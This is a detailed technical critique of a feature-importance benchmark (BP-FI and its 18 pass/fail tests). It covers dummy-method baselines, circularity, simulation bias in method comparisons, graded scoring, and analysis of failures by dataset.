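Many methods can produce scores that add up to 1 or scores that add up to 0, but not both. Software that always rescales its scores to add up to 1 cannot return a total of 0. Three random-forest scores failed only on the datasets that require a total of 0. AdaBoost, which combines many simple models, failed only on three of the four XOR datasets, where its scores added up to 0 instead of 1. A support vector machine called lssvmRadial came closest to passing every test, with two failures. It gave 0.5 to every feature in Datasets 6 and 7, for totals of 1.5 and 2 instead of 0.

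Pries and colleagues call this an "efficiency" test, after the Shapley property that the scores add up to the worth of the full set of features. But a Shapley method can have this property and still fail the test, which requires the scores to add up to 1. For example, if worth is mutual information in bits, the scores for Dataset 1 correctly add up to 3, because Y has eight equally likely values and the features determine which one occurs.

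### What a fail and a pass imply

For most of the tests, a fail means that one implementation of a method, at its default settings, violated a requirement by more than 0.01 in a single run. This refutes a general claim that the implementation has the property, but other implementations of the same method may still have it. For example, the collection includes scikit-learn's implementation of mutual information and at least two from R packages, but only the one from FSinR, an R package, passed Test 18. The others may have failed only because they use natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms.

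A method may also fail a test for a reason that has little to do with the property in the test's name. Test 16 is supposed to check whether the order of the features matters. It compares Dataset 4 with Dataset 5, and each probability dataset with the one in which p and 1 − p are swapped. The feature values in these pairs also differ, although Pries and colleagues describe the pairs as identical apart from the order of the features and rows. When p is 1, both features have values of 0 and 2, and when p is 0, they have values of 1 and 3.

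Such relabelling doesn't change BP-FI's scores, but it can change scikit-learn's chi-squared score, another method in the collection, which treats the values as counts. The feature that determines Y scores 1,000 when its values are 0 and 2, but 500 when they are 1 and 3. The chi-squared score therefore fails the order test, even though it is calculated separately for each feature and so cannot depend on column order.

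Randomness can also cause a failure. Pries and colleagues ran the random-forest method from the earlier example twice on Dataset 3, and the original feature scored 11.7 the first time and 12.0 the second. With that much variation, a method will almost certainly fail Test 16 even if order has no effect on it. Pries and colleagues consider randomness undesirable in itself. They acknowledge that averaging repeated runs would have given a better picture of these methods, but they had too many methods to do this.

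A pass is much weaker evidence than a fail, since it means only that the chosen datasets contained no counterexample. Correlation coefficients, for example, can be as low as −1, so they do not have the property behind Test 4. But no feature in the 28 datasets is negatively correlated with Y, so correlation fails the test only if the software returns NaN instead of zero for the constant column in Dataset 7, where the correlation is 0/0. Even a program that ignored the data and gave every feature an importance of zero would pass the symmetry and order tests.

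Tests 13 and 14 reverse this logic. They check whether adding a feature can raise or lower another feature's score, which a single example can prove. A fail is inconclusive because the method might show the change on other data. However, random variation can produce a false pass. The random-forest score rose by 0.3 on identical data, thirty times the increase that Test 13 requires.

### The circularity objection

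BP-FI passed all 18 tests. Pries and colleagues say this was "as expected", because they had already proved that BP-FI has the properties. The perfect score usefully checks their code, but it provides no new evidence that BP-FI is a good measure of importance. The developers of another method could turn its proven properties into tests and get a perfect score too.

Catav and colleagues' score shows how this could happen. It is the largest amount that a feature adds to any set of other features. Adding a feature to a dataset creates more sets to choose from, so the scores of the existing features can never fall. Catav and colleagues consider this a virtue, but it means that their score can never pass Test 14, which requires a fall. BP-FI would fail a test that required scores never to fall.

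In reply to the objection, Pries and colleagues argue for most of the properties individually, without appealing to BP-FI. For example, a score of 4.2 is hard to interpret if nobody knows the highest possible score, and they see no reason why anyone would want importance to depend on column order. They also accept that some tests are harder than others and that some properties will matter more to some users. They describe their aim as testing whether other methods have the properties, "not necessarily finding the best and most fair ranking".

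These replies work well for some of the tests. Few people would defend a method whose scores change when the columns are reordered, no matter who wrote the test. The replies work less well for Tests 6 and 7, since the only reason the paper gives for the bounds is that they are useful in later proofs. Tests 13 and 14 are harder to defend, because they fail any method that keeps other features from affecting a score. Pries and colleagues describe that effect as something users need to be aware of, which is a reason for caution. Despite its modest aim, the paper also draws a comparative conclusion, calling it "a significant step forwards" that BP-FI passes many more tests than any other method.

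To measure how much the battery favours BP-FI, we can keep the Shapley formula but replace the measure of dependence. Let v(S) be the mutual information between S and Y divided by the entropy of Y, which is Y's total uncertainty. This measure also runs from 0 to 1, and its Shapley values pass 17 of the 18 tests, failing only Test 6. In Dataset 8 the ten-bin feature gets 0.11, but the lower bound is 0.89/3 = 0.30. If the bound were also based on mutual information, it would be 0.32/3 = 0.11, and the method would pass. Shapley values of explained variance, calculated from the best possible predictions, pass 16 tests and fail Tests 3 and 6.

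The battery therefore strongly favours Shapley values of measures that run from 0 to 1 and detect every kind of relationship, but only slightly favours the Berkelmans-Pries measure in particular. BP-FI has a large lead partly because the collection did not include Shapley values of this normalised mutual information.

It is also possible to write a reasonable test that BP-FI fails, because of the weakness in its dependence measure described earlier. Suppose a blood test matches a diagnosis Y exactly if the sample is fresh, but is no better than a coin toss if the sample is old. Half of the samples are fresh, and half of the patients have the disease, whatever the age of their sample. Let X₁ be the freshness of the sample and X₂ the test result. BP-FI then works out as follows:

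1. X₁ alone carries no information about Y, so Dep(Y|X₁) = 0.
2. Given only a positive result, the probability of disease is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. Given a negative result, it is ¼. Either way, the best guess is right 75% of the time, so Dep(Y|X₂) = ½.
3. Given both features, the diagnosis is certain for fresh samples and a coin toss for old ones. The best guess is still right 75% of the time, so Dep(Y|X₁, X₂) = ½.
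4. X₁ adds nothing in either order, so BP-FI gives it zero, and X₂ gets ½.

A doctor would want to know whether the sample was fresh, because freshness separates reliable test results from worthless ones. Adding freshness to the test result raises explained variance from 25% to 50%. On this dataset, BP-FI would fail a test that requires a positive score for any feature that improves predicted probabilities. Test 9 could not detect the problem even if the battery included this dataset, because it defines a feature as irrelevant if it adds nothing to the Berkelmans-Pries dependence, and freshness adds nothing to it.

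### How a simulation can favour any method

Developers often run the comparisons of their own statistical methods, and the results can be misleading even when nobody has proved them in advance. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, demonstrated this with AINET, a prediction method they invented for the purpose. AINET is a variant of the elastic net, a regression method that shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting. It uses importance scores from a random forest to decide how much to shrink each coefficient. They did not expect AINET to predict any better than the ordinary elastic net on their data, although it sounds sensible.

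They first registered a plan to compare AINET with the elastic net, the adaptive elastic net, logistic regression and a random forest. The plan covered sample sizes from 100 to 5,000 and other conditions typical of medical prediction. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. As they had expected, AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net and no better than logistic regression.

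Then they made three changes:

1. They altered the data so that only a few features mattered and one effect was nonlinear. AINET now outperformed logistic regression when the data had few cases of the outcome per feature.
2. They removed the elastic net from the comparison, because AINET still barely improved on it.
3. They reported only the conditions with few cases per feature.

AINET now looked better than established methods. The researchers also had an excuse for each change that a reviewer might accept. They could say, for example, that journals want concise results, or that they had designed AINET for data with many features. Pawel and colleagues stress that researchers rarely do this maliciously. People tend to interpret ambiguous information in their own favour and are good at finding justifications afterwards.

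One questionable practice they list is tuning a favoured method while leaving its competitors at their default settings. Pries and colleagues used defaults throughout, but this mainly affected the other methods, because BP-FI uses no prediction model and the datasets needed no binning, so it had little to tune. Pries and colleagues acknowledge that different settings could have changed how many tests the other methods failed.

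Pawel and colleagues had to adjust their simulation until AINET looked good, whereas Pries and colleagues knew before they ran anything that BP-FI would pass. For Pries and colleagues, the main risk of bias was in choosing which properties to test.

### Remedies

Pawel and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means publishing the plan for a simulation before running it and recording any later changes. Readers can then see whether the researchers switched datasets or measures after seeing the results. They concede that someone could still run simulations until the results look good and only then register a plan. Preregistration would also do little to address the circularity objection, since researchers can preregister tests that they have already proved their method will pass.

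They also suggest hiding the names of the methods until the analysis is ready. Researchers making decisions such as how to treat NaN would then not know whether a rule helped or hurt their own method. They want reviewers to encourage authors to look for conditions in which their method should do worse than others or break down. For BP-FI, the blood-test dataset would be a good place to look.

Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, propose separating the design of methods from the design of tests. Researchers would first collect their field's existing methods, data-generating processes and performance measures into a shared benchmark. Anyone with a new method would then run it on the existing datasets instead of designing new ones. Researchers would submit new datasets and measures as separate contributions and use them to evaluate the existing methods. Bartoš and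 colleagues built a prototype for methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results.

To keep one group from skewing the initial benchmark, they suggest that researchers with opposing views build it together, or that some groups prepare the data while others implement the methods. The second arrangement would also make it more likely that someone who knows a method well sets it up. Developers often know competitors' methods less well than their own and may implement them badly without realising it.

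The later version of the study, a chapter of the doctoral dissertation *Fundamentals of Data Science* (Pries, 2023), repeats the same 18 tests with identical pass and fail counts, so it does not provide an independent check on the results.

A shared benchmark would make it harder to design tests around a new method. But its designers would still have to agree on what importance means, or keep a separate set of correct scores for each definition.

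## What the number of passed tests measures

Pries and colleagues also ranked the 468 methods by the number of tests they passed. BP-FI came first, passing all 18. Five methods tied for second with 11 passes each, and the other fourteen in the published top 20 passed 10 each. The average was 6.2 passes, and 424 methods failed more than half of the tests.

Eleven passes is hard to judge without knowing how many a method could get by ignoring the data. Three of the study's four authors had already made this argument about prediction models. In *The Dutch Draw*, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) call a performance score without a frame of reference "basically meaningless". For example, if 80% of the rows are positive, a model with an F1 score of 0.8 does worse than labelling every row positive, which scores 0.89. Their baseline labels a random share of the rows positive, using whichever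 share gives the best expected score. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that no classifier that ignores the features can beat this baseline, provided the measure does not depend on the order of the rows.

### Two methods that ignore the data

Pries and colleagues did not report a baseline of this kind for their test battery, but the test definitions are enough to calculate one by hand for two dummy methods. One gives every feature a score of zero, and the other gives each of n features a score of 1/n.

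| Test | All zeros | Equal shares (1/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct total | Fail: 0 where the total should be 1 | Fail: 1 where the total should be 0 |
| 2. Stable total | Pass: always 0 | Pass: always 1 |
| 3. Symmetry | Pass: all scores equal | Pass: all scores equal |
| 4. No score below 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 5. No score above 1 | Pass | Pass |
| 6. Lower bound, Dep(Y\|X)/n | Fail: 0 is too low | Pass: Dep(Y\|X) is at most 1 |
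| 7. Upper bound, Dep(Y\|all features) | Pass | Fail: positive scores where nothing predicts Y |
| 8. Irrelevant features get zero | Pass | Fail |
| 9. Only irrelevant features get zero | Fail | Pass: no score is zero |
| 10. Dataset 11 gives 1, 0, 0 | Fail | Fail: gives ⅓ to each |
| 11. Fully informative feature on top | Pass: all features tie | Pass: all features tie |
| 12. Fewer bins, no higher score | Pass: scores equal | Pass: scores equal |
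| 13. Some score rises | Fail: scores never change | Fail: shares only shrink |
| 14. Some score falls | Fail: scores never change | Pass: ⅓ falls to ¼ |
| 15. A clone does not raise the original | Pass: stays at 0 | Pass: the share shrinks |
| 16. Column order does not matter | Pass | Pass |
| 17. Exact XOR values | Fail | Fail: gives ⅓ to each of three features |
| 18. Exact probability values | Fail | Fail: correct only for p = ½ |
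| **Total passed** | **10** | **11** |

The all-zero method would tie with the last fourteen methods in the top 20, and the equal-share method would tie for second place. Both would rank above all 424 methods that failed more than half of the tests.

The equal-share method would pass a twelfth test if it gave zero to a feature that is alone in its dataset and 1/n to each feature otherwise. The first XOR feature would then score 0 alone and ½ once the second feature is added. Test 13 requires this kind of increase, assuming it compares the same two datasets as Test 14. The method would still pass the other 11 tests, because the only dataset with a single feature is one where the correct score is zero. With 12 passes, it would outscore every method in the collection except BP-FI.

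### The "null" entry

The published top 20 contains a method called "null", with 10 passes and 8 failures. Its name and score suggest that it is the all-zero method, and the software documentation supports this.

The entry combines an importance score called FIRM with a model called null. Greenwell and Boehmke (2020) describe FIRM in *Variable Importance Plots*, which introduces the R package vip. FIRM measures how flat a feature's effect is. The software sets the feature to one value in every row, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. According to the *vi_firm* documentation, the score is the standard deviation of these averages for a numerical feature and a quarter of their range for a categorical one.

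The null model comes from caret, another R package. According to its documentation, caret's *nullModel* is non-informative and always predicts the most common class when Y is categorical. The averages are therefore the same for every value of a feature, so their spread and the feature's importance are both zero. The published table gives only the total for each method, so the results cannot be compared test by test, but the total matches the calculation.

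The list of methods contains a second null entry, which did not reach the top 20. It uses caret's own importance function instead of FIRM. Greenwell and Boehmke note that this function can also calculate scores from the data without using the fitted model. This probably explains the different result.

The random-forest score that passed Tests 10, 17 and 18 has 10 passes in total, the same as the null entry, so the two methods rank level. If the null entry gave only zeros, it passed none of those three tests. The Fechner correlation was correct on all eleven probability datasets but did not make the top 20.

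### Easy passes, equal weights and overlap

Many of the tests forbid something, such as a negative score or a change when the columns are reordered. A method that gives every feature the same score will always pass most of these tests. Some tests would be more informative with an extra condition. For example, Test 11 could require a fully informative feature to score higher than any irrelevant feature in the same dataset. Both dummy methods would then fail, because they give the two kinds of feature equal scores.

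The ranking also adds one point for every test passed, although Pries and colleagues accept that some tests are harder than others. Only 5 methods got the exact values right on all the probability datasets, while 438 avoided negative scores.

Giving more weight to tests that more methods failed does not solve the problem. If each test is worth one point for every method that failed it, the all-zero method gets 45% of the points and the equal-share method gets 52%. Cramér's V, a measure of association and one of the five methods in second place, gets 53%. The dummy methods score this well because they can trivially pass tests that many real methods fail. For example, both pass the symmetry test, which 421 methods failed.

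Some tests also overlap. A method that passes Test 7 must pass Test 5, because the upper bound in Test 7 is never above 1. Passing Tests 1 and 4 practically guarantees passing Tests 5 and 7, because if no score is negative and the scores add up to the total dependence, no score can exceed that total.

Several failures can also have the same cause. Suppose someone multiplied all of BP-FI's scores by 100 to express them as percentages. The scores would contain the same information, but BP-FI would fail Tests 1, 5, 7, 10, 17 and 18. It would pass 12 tests, the same number as the modified equal-share method.

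### How many different methods?

The statement that 424 of 468 methods failed more than half of the tests depends on how methods are counted. Pries and colleagues report 196 base methods, but their published list has 202 entries, including BP-FI. Those 202 entries give exactly 468 methods when each listed combination of a method and a learning algorithm is counted separately.

Fourteen base methods account for 55% of the collection. Ten of them appear with 19 learning algorithms each, which makes 190 entries. The other four are versions of SAGE, which appear with 17 algorithms each and add 68 entries. Five of the 14 are different procedures in the SHAP software for calculating Shapley-type values, and they account for 95 entries. If one of these procedures fails a test for a reason unrelated to the learning algorithm, the same failure can count 19 times.

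Some of the base methods measure importance in the same way. FIRM counts as 35 base methods because it is applied to 35 models, and caret's importance function counts as 62. Two of the five methods in second place are the same measure, symmetrical uncertainty, from two software packages. The pass rates therefore describe this collection of methods, and adding more learning algorithms could change them without adding any new way of measuring importance.

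### Graded scores

Pass/fail tests also give the same result for a near miss and a complete failure. The November 2026 study by Yasenov and Adams-Cohen instead measures how close the estimated importances are to the correct ones.

The 48 scenarios, each repeated 50 times, cover every combination of two sample sizes (200 and 1,000 rows), two numbers of features (10 and 50), three correlations within pairs of features (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and four formulas for Y. The formulas are a plain sum, a sum in which terms count only when positive, a sum of different curves, and a sum of products of two terms. In the ten-feature datasets, three features enter the formula for Y, one is a proxy, and six are irrelevant.

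The researchers compared six prediction models. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 are tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that use the labelled rows as context and need no further training on each dataset. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost combine many decision trees, and the elastic net is a linear model. To estimate marginal importance, the researchers trained each model on one feature at a time. They used leave-one-out refitting for conditional importance and SAGE for Shapley importance.

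They graded the results in three ways:

- **F1** measures whether the method finds the right features. If k features have a correct importance above zero, it is the share of the k highest-scoring features that belong to this group.
- **Rank correlation** measures whether the features are in the right order. It runs from −1 to 1 and leaves out the irrelevant features, which make up 60% of the total and would otherwise dominate the result.
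- **Normalised error** measures whether the relative sizes are right. Both sets of scores are first divided by the sum of their absolute values. The error is the square root of the average squared difference, so 0 is perfect.

Because of the normalisation, expressing scores as percentages makes no difference to any of these measures. The table gives the average results for the sum of curves:

| Importance | Measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
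|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | F1 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774 to 0.845 | 0.549 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.921 | 0.911 | 0.809 to 0.868 | −0.028 |
| | Normalised error | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.053 to 0.098 | 0.139 |
| Conditional | F1 | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.903 to 0.908 | 0.517 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.743 to 0.779 | 0.210 |
| | Normalised error | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.027 to 0.031 | 0.163 |
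| Shapley | F1 | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.896 to 0.906 | 0.485 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788 to 0.816 | −0.039 |
| | Normalised error | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.057 to 0.061 | 0.207 |

The Shapley results cover only the ten-feature datasets, so their errors are not directly comparable with those for the other two definitions.

The foundation models' clearest advantage is in marginal importance, where they beat the boosted trees on all three measures. For conditional importance, they are better at ranking features and estimating relative sizes, but about equally good at finding the right features. For Shapley importance, the differences are too small to tell which models are better, because the typical standard error of a rank correlation in a single scenario is 0.026, about as large as the gap between the best and worst of these five models.

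The averages also don't show an exception in which the boosted trees scored higher. With products of terms, 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, their F1 score for conditional importance averaged 0.75, compared with 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2.

Some of the advantage in marginal importance may come from how the models were tuned. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned the boosted trees on all the features and reused the same settings, including the number of trees, for models with a single feature. Those settings can make a single-feature model too complex and cause it to overfit. They acknowledge that separate tuning could change the size of the gap.

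Every average error in the table is larger than the 0.01 that Pries and colleagues allow. A pass/fail test with that tolerance would usually fail both TabPFN-3's marginal scores, which have an average error of 0.014, and the elastic net's Shapley scores, which have an average error of 0.207.

Using several measures also helps identify what went wrong. On the sum of curves, the elastic net assigned only 7% of its marginal importance to features whose correct importance was zero, while the boosted trees assigned 45% to 62%. But the elastic net's rank correlation was close to zero, so its scores gave almost no information about the order of the features that did matter.

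### Dummy methods for graded scores

Graded scores need a baseline too. The correct Shapley values in the ten-feature datasets follow from the published formulas, so it is possible to calculate the normalised error of the equal-share method. The table compares its average error over the three correlations with the results of the real models:

| Formula for Y | Foundation models and boosted trees | Elastic net | Equal shares |
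|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.044 to 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.16 |
| Sum of curves | 0.055 to 0.061 | 0.207 | 0.16 |
| Products | 0.056 to 0.084 | 0.238 | 0.15 |

On the plain sum, the elastic net is as good as any other model. On the other two formulas, it does worse than picking features at random. Its F1 score on the products is 0.362, while random picking would average 0.37. This is expected, because a linear model cannot represent a product of two independent terms, but it is hard to recognise from the number 0.238 alone.

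*Fundamentals of Data Science* mentions judging a prediction model's score by its position between a baseline and a perfect "oracle". The same approach works here. If equal shares score 0 and a perfect result scores 1, TabPFN-3's error of 0.057 on the products becomes 0.62, and the elastic net's becomes −0.59.

### When a graded score is undefined

Some results have no graded score. F1 is undefined if no feature has a correct importance above zero. The rank correlation is undefined if all the scores it compares are equal, and the normalised error is undefined if all the scores are zero, because normalising them would mean dividing by zero.

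This matters most for the elastic net on the products. When Yasenov and Adams-Cohen estimated conditional importance, the elastic net gave every feature a score of exactly zero in 262 of 600 runs, as the all-zero method would. The normalised error was undefined in these runs, and the rank correlation was undefined in 288. The published averages leave out undefined results, so they cover only about half of the runs and none of those in which every score was zero. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do report how many runs are missing.

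For marginal importance on the products, the correct score is zero for every feature, so all three measures are undefined. The researchers instead add up the absolute values of the estimated scores and divide by the variance of Y. The result should be zero, but it averaged 0.07 for TabPFN-3, 0.32 for TabICLv2 and between 1.7 and 6.5 for the boosted trees. The elastic net did best, with 0.007, but the all-zero method would get 0. A low value shows that a method avoids false positives, but not whether it can find features that matter in combination.

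### Reporting results

A benchmark should include dummy methods and publish their scores with the others. In the battery by Pries and colleagues, two dummy methods, the modified equal-share method and the all-zero method, between them pass every test except 1, 10, 17 and 18. The tests they pass are still useful for screening, since a method that fails one may have a serious flaw, but passing them is weak evidence of quality. On the remaining four tests, BP-FI gets 4 points, the random-forest score 3, Cramér's V 1 and the dummy methods 0. The random-forest score ranks above Cramér's V on these four, although it passed one test fewer overall.

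Other dummy methods can expose further weaknesses. For example, a program that always gave 1 to the first column and 0 to the rest would pass Test 10, because the only useful feature in Dataset 11 comes first. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen prevent this by randomly reassigning the features' roles to columns in every repetition.

Knowing which tests a method passes is more informative than knowing only the total. The next table groups the 18 tests by form. The column for Cramér's V was calculated by hand, on the assumption that the software gives a constant feature a score of zero. The resulting total matches the published total of 11.

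| Form of test | Tests | All zeros | Equal shares | Cramér's V | BP-FI as percentages | BP-FI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged output | 2, 3, 15, 16 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bounds | 4–7, 11, 12 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Zero importance | 8, 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact values | 1, 10, 17, 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Change required | 13, 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **11** | **11** | **12** | **18** |

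Even this profile omits some differences. The equal-share method and Cramér's V each pass a different one of the two tests of zero importance. Cramér's V correctly gives zero to irrelevant features but wrongly gives zero to the XOR features as well, while the equal-share method never gives any feature zero. A full report should therefore include each method's result on each test.

If a benchmark combines the results into one number, its designers should choose the weights to fit a stated purpose before running the methods. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), an article from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, likewise stresses that the right importance method depends on the use case. An analyst who wants to remove useless columns needs a method that passes both tests of zero importance, but can ignore the scale of the scores. For that purpose, BP-FI expressed as percentages would be as good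 as the original, and both dummy methods would fail. An analyst who wants to report each feature's share of the total dependence also needs the exact values, but could divide the percentages by 100 before testing them.

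## Breaking failures down by dataset

Test 18 requires a method to return p and 1−p, to within 0.01, on all eleven probability datasets. Five methods passed, 459 failed and 4 gave no result. A method fails whether it misses one score by 0.02 or is wrong by hundreds on every dataset. Pries and colleagues also published failure counts for each dataset and each feature, which help to distinguish these cases.

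### The five methods that passed

The five are BP-FI, one random-forest score, and three methods that score each feature separately. Those three are mutual information and rough-set consistency, both from the R package FSinR, and the Fechner correlation. All five also passed Test 10. On the two XOR datasets in Test 17, the three single-feature methods gave every feature a score of zero.

The three single-feature methods reach p by different routes:

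- Mutual information between X₁ and Y is p bits.
- Rough-set consistency is the share of rows whose feature value always occurs with the same value of Y. Even values of X₁ determine Y and odd ones do not, so the share is p.
- The Fechner correlation is the share of rows in which the feature and Y lie on the same side of their averages, minus the share in which they lie on opposite sides. X₁ and Y always agree when Y depends on X₁ and agree half the time otherwise, so the difference is p.

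The three results match only because the data contain no noise. Suppose someone flipped Y in 1% of the rows for every combination of feature values. Rough-set consistency would fall to zero, because no value of X₁ would determine Y with certainty. Mutual information would fall to 0.92p, and the Fechner correlation to 0.98p, the same score BP-FI would give. The Fechner correlation's weakness is that swapping the labels 0 and 1 of Y would change its score from p to −p, although X₁ would be just as informative.

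### Failures by dataset and feature

The table combines two sets of counts from Pries and colleagues. The columns for X₁ and X₂ count methods that returned a number more than 0.01 from the correct score. The NaN counts are separate and are the same for both features. The last column counts methods that failed the dataset as a whole.

| p | Correct scores | X₁ wrong | X₂ wrong | NaN | Dataset failed |
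|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 82 | 352 | 4 | 399 |
| 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 412 | 434 | 3 | 438 |
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 434 | 438 | 3 | 441 |
| 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 435 | 441 | 3 | 445 |
| 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 439 | 436 | 3 | 442 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 423 | 422 | 3 | 427 |
| 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 448 | 447 | 3 | 451 |
| 0.7 | 0.7, 0.3 | 449 | 446 | 3 | 453 |
| 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 446 | 444 | 3 | 450 |
| 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 444 | 435 | 3 | 450 |
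| 1 | 1, 0 | 352 | 86 | 5 | 405 |

When p is 0, X₁ is useless and X₂ determines Y. Only 82 methods scored X₁ incorrectly, but 352 scored X₂ incorrectly, and more than 310 were wrong only on X₂. Since zero is the same on every scale, many of these methods may have identified the useful feature but scored it on a different scale. For example, a method that returns 0 for X₁ and 100 for X₂ identifies the useful feature but still fails the test.

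When p increases to 0.1, the number of methods that are wrong about X₁ rises from 82 to 412. These methods are therefore much better at identifying a useless feature than at giving a slightly useful one the exact score.

The fixed tolerance also makes small scores easier to get right. An error of 0.01 is 10% of a score of 0.1 but about 1% of a score of 0.9. For example, Pearson's correlation gives 0.096 and 0.862 when p is 0.1, so it is close enough for X₁ but not for X₂. More methods missed the larger score than the smaller one on seven of the eight datasets where p is not 0, 0.5 or 1.

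Fewer methods failed at p = 0.5 than at 0.4 or 0.6. Any method whose scores are equal and add up to 1 passes at p = 0.5, even if it ignores the data. At most 41 methods passed this dataset, including the five that passed all eleven datasets. Up to 36 methods therefore passed at p = 0.5 but failed at another value of p, so a pass on this dataset alone is weak evidence that a method is correct.

The basic XOR dataset has the same weakness, because its correct scores are also ½ and ½. Adding an irrelevant feature helps, because a method that splits importance equally would then give each feature ⅓, which is wrong. When Pries and colleagues added such a feature, the number of methods that were wrong about X₁ rose from 353 to 369, and the number wrong about X₂ rose from 351 to 364. Equal splitting could explain some of this increase. An irrelevant feature would make the p = 0.5 dataset more informative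 too.

### Wrong scale or wrong proportions

A method can fail because its scores are in the wrong units or because it splits credit wrongly among the features. Dividing each score by the method's total distinguishes these failures because it removes the units and keeps the proportions.

For example, the R package FSinR calculates mutual information with base-2 logarithms (Rodriguez, *R/entropy.R*), so the result is in bits and equals p. Another R package, infotheo, uses natural logarithms, so its results are in nats and must be multiplied by 1.4427 to convert them to bits (Meyer, *Information-Theoretic Measures*). Without the conversion, X₁ scores 0.693p, and the method fails on all eleven datasets.

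This could help explain why only the FSinR version passed Test 18. The "R Mutual Information" entry probably uses infotheo, which Pries and colleagues cite as a source for that group of methods. The scikit-learn score and two related scores from the Python package ITMO_FS may have failed for the same reason, or because they estimate mutual information differently. Totals of 0.693 on every probability dataset would suggest that these methods use natural logarithms, but the study does not report their totals.

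The next table lists the values of several measures when p is 0.1, calculated from their definitions. The last two columns show how many of the eleven datasets each measure would pass before and after dividing its scores by their total.

| Measure | X₁ | X₂ | Share of X₁ | Passed as returned | Passed as shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, bits | 0.100 | 0.900 | 10% | 11 | 11 |
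| Mutual information, nats | 0.069 | 0.624 | 10% | 0 | 11 |
| Gain ratio | 0.068 | 0.613 | 10% | 2 | 11 |
| Symmetrical uncertainty | 0.081 | 0.729 | 10% | 2 | 11 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.096 | 0.862 | 10% | 2 | 11 |
| Cramér's V | 0.316 | 0.949 | 25% | 2 | 3 |
| Equal shares | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% | 1 | 1 |

In Rodriguez's code, the gain ratio is mutual information divided by the entropy of the feature. Symmetrical uncertainty is twice the mutual information divided by the sum of the entropies of the feature and Y. On a probability dataset, both features have the same entropy, so each measure scales their mutual information by the same factor and keeps the proportions the same. But the entropy depends on p, so no single conversion factor would correct the scores on all eleven datasets.

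Cramér's V instead overstates the weaker feature's share, because it gives the features scores of √p and √(1−p). After rescaling, the scores are right only when p is 0, ½ or 1. At p = ½, it passes only because the features should tie, which is another reason not to rely on that dataset.

The published results on totals also show that some methods got the proportions wrong. In Test 1, three random-forest scores, AdaBoost and lssvmRadial (a support vector machine) failed only on datasets outside the probability family, so their totals were 1, within the tolerance, on all eleven probability datasets. Only one of them, a random-forest score, passed Test 18, so the other four must have divided the total incorrectly at least once.

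A wrong scale doesn't affect a ranking, but it would mislead someone who reads 0.069 as 6.9% of the total. Greenwell and Boehmke also stress that users should understand the scale of importance scores before interpreting them. Rescaling is not always safe, because if every feature is irrelevant, tiny errors such as 0.001 and 0.003 would become shares of 25% and 75%.

### Why do mirror-image datasets give different results?

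The correct scores for p = 0.1 are those for p = 0.9 in reverse order, so both datasets should be equally difficult. But in all five such pairs, fewer methods failed when p was below ½. The differences are 6, 12, 9, 8 and 9 methods, from the pair 0 and 1 to the pair 0.4 and 0.6. Pries and colleagues call this unexpected because, in their description, only the order of the features and rows differs. They do not explain it in this paper or in the later version in *Fundamentals of Data Science*.

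The largest difference for a single feature is at a correct score of 0.1, where 412 methods were wrong about the feature when it was X₁ and 435 were wrong when it was X₂.

But the feature values differ too. To turn the p = 0.1 dataset into the p = 0.9 dataset, someone would have to swap the columns and also exchange 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. This suggests several possible causes, none of which anyone has tested:

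- **Feature values.** Some methods treat the values as quantities, so replacing 0 with 1 can change their scores. Scikit-learn's chi-squared score is one of them, but it fails on both datasets in each pair and so cannot explain the gap.
- **Ties between columns.** If a tree finds two equally good splits, its software may choose the one in the first column. Swapping the columns would then change which feature gets the credit.
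- **Unshuffled rows.** Suppose the rows in which Y depends on X₁ come first, and a method measures importance on the last 200 of 1,000 rows. At p = 0.1, Y depends on X₂ in all 200, so the measured importances would be 0 and 1. At p = 0.9, Y depends on each feature in 100 of them, so both importances would be ½.
- **Randomness.** Some methods give different scores each time they run. If each pair were equally likely to differ in either direction, all five would differ in the same direction one time in 16. The pairs are not independent, because the same methods ran on all of them, so this figure is only a rough guide.
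- **Missing results.** A method that gives no result on one dataset and fails on its mirror image would also create a gap. The published counts do not list missing results for each probability dataset.

Another comparison in the study suggests that column order or randomness could produce a gap of this size. Datasets 4 and 5 contain the same features with the same values in a different order. The total differed from Dataset 1 for 311 methods on Dataset 4 and 299 on Dataset 5, a difference of 12.

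Changing one thing at a time would separate the first four causes:

| Rerun | Cause that a change in scores would support |
|---|---|
| Same data, new random seed | Randomness |
| Swap the columns only | Ties between columns, or another effect of column order |
| Exchange 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 only | Feature values |
| Shuffle the rows only | Unshuffled rows |

For methods that involve randomness, the researchers would need to repeat each rerun many times and compare averages. They should also try the changes in combination, since column order might matter only for certain feature values.

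The best methods to rerun are the 288 that failed Test 16, the order test, because that test compares the same five pairs. A method that passes one dataset and fails its mirror image will usually also fail Test 16, so most of the methods behind the gap are probably among the 288. The reruns would also show how many of the 288 really depend on column order.
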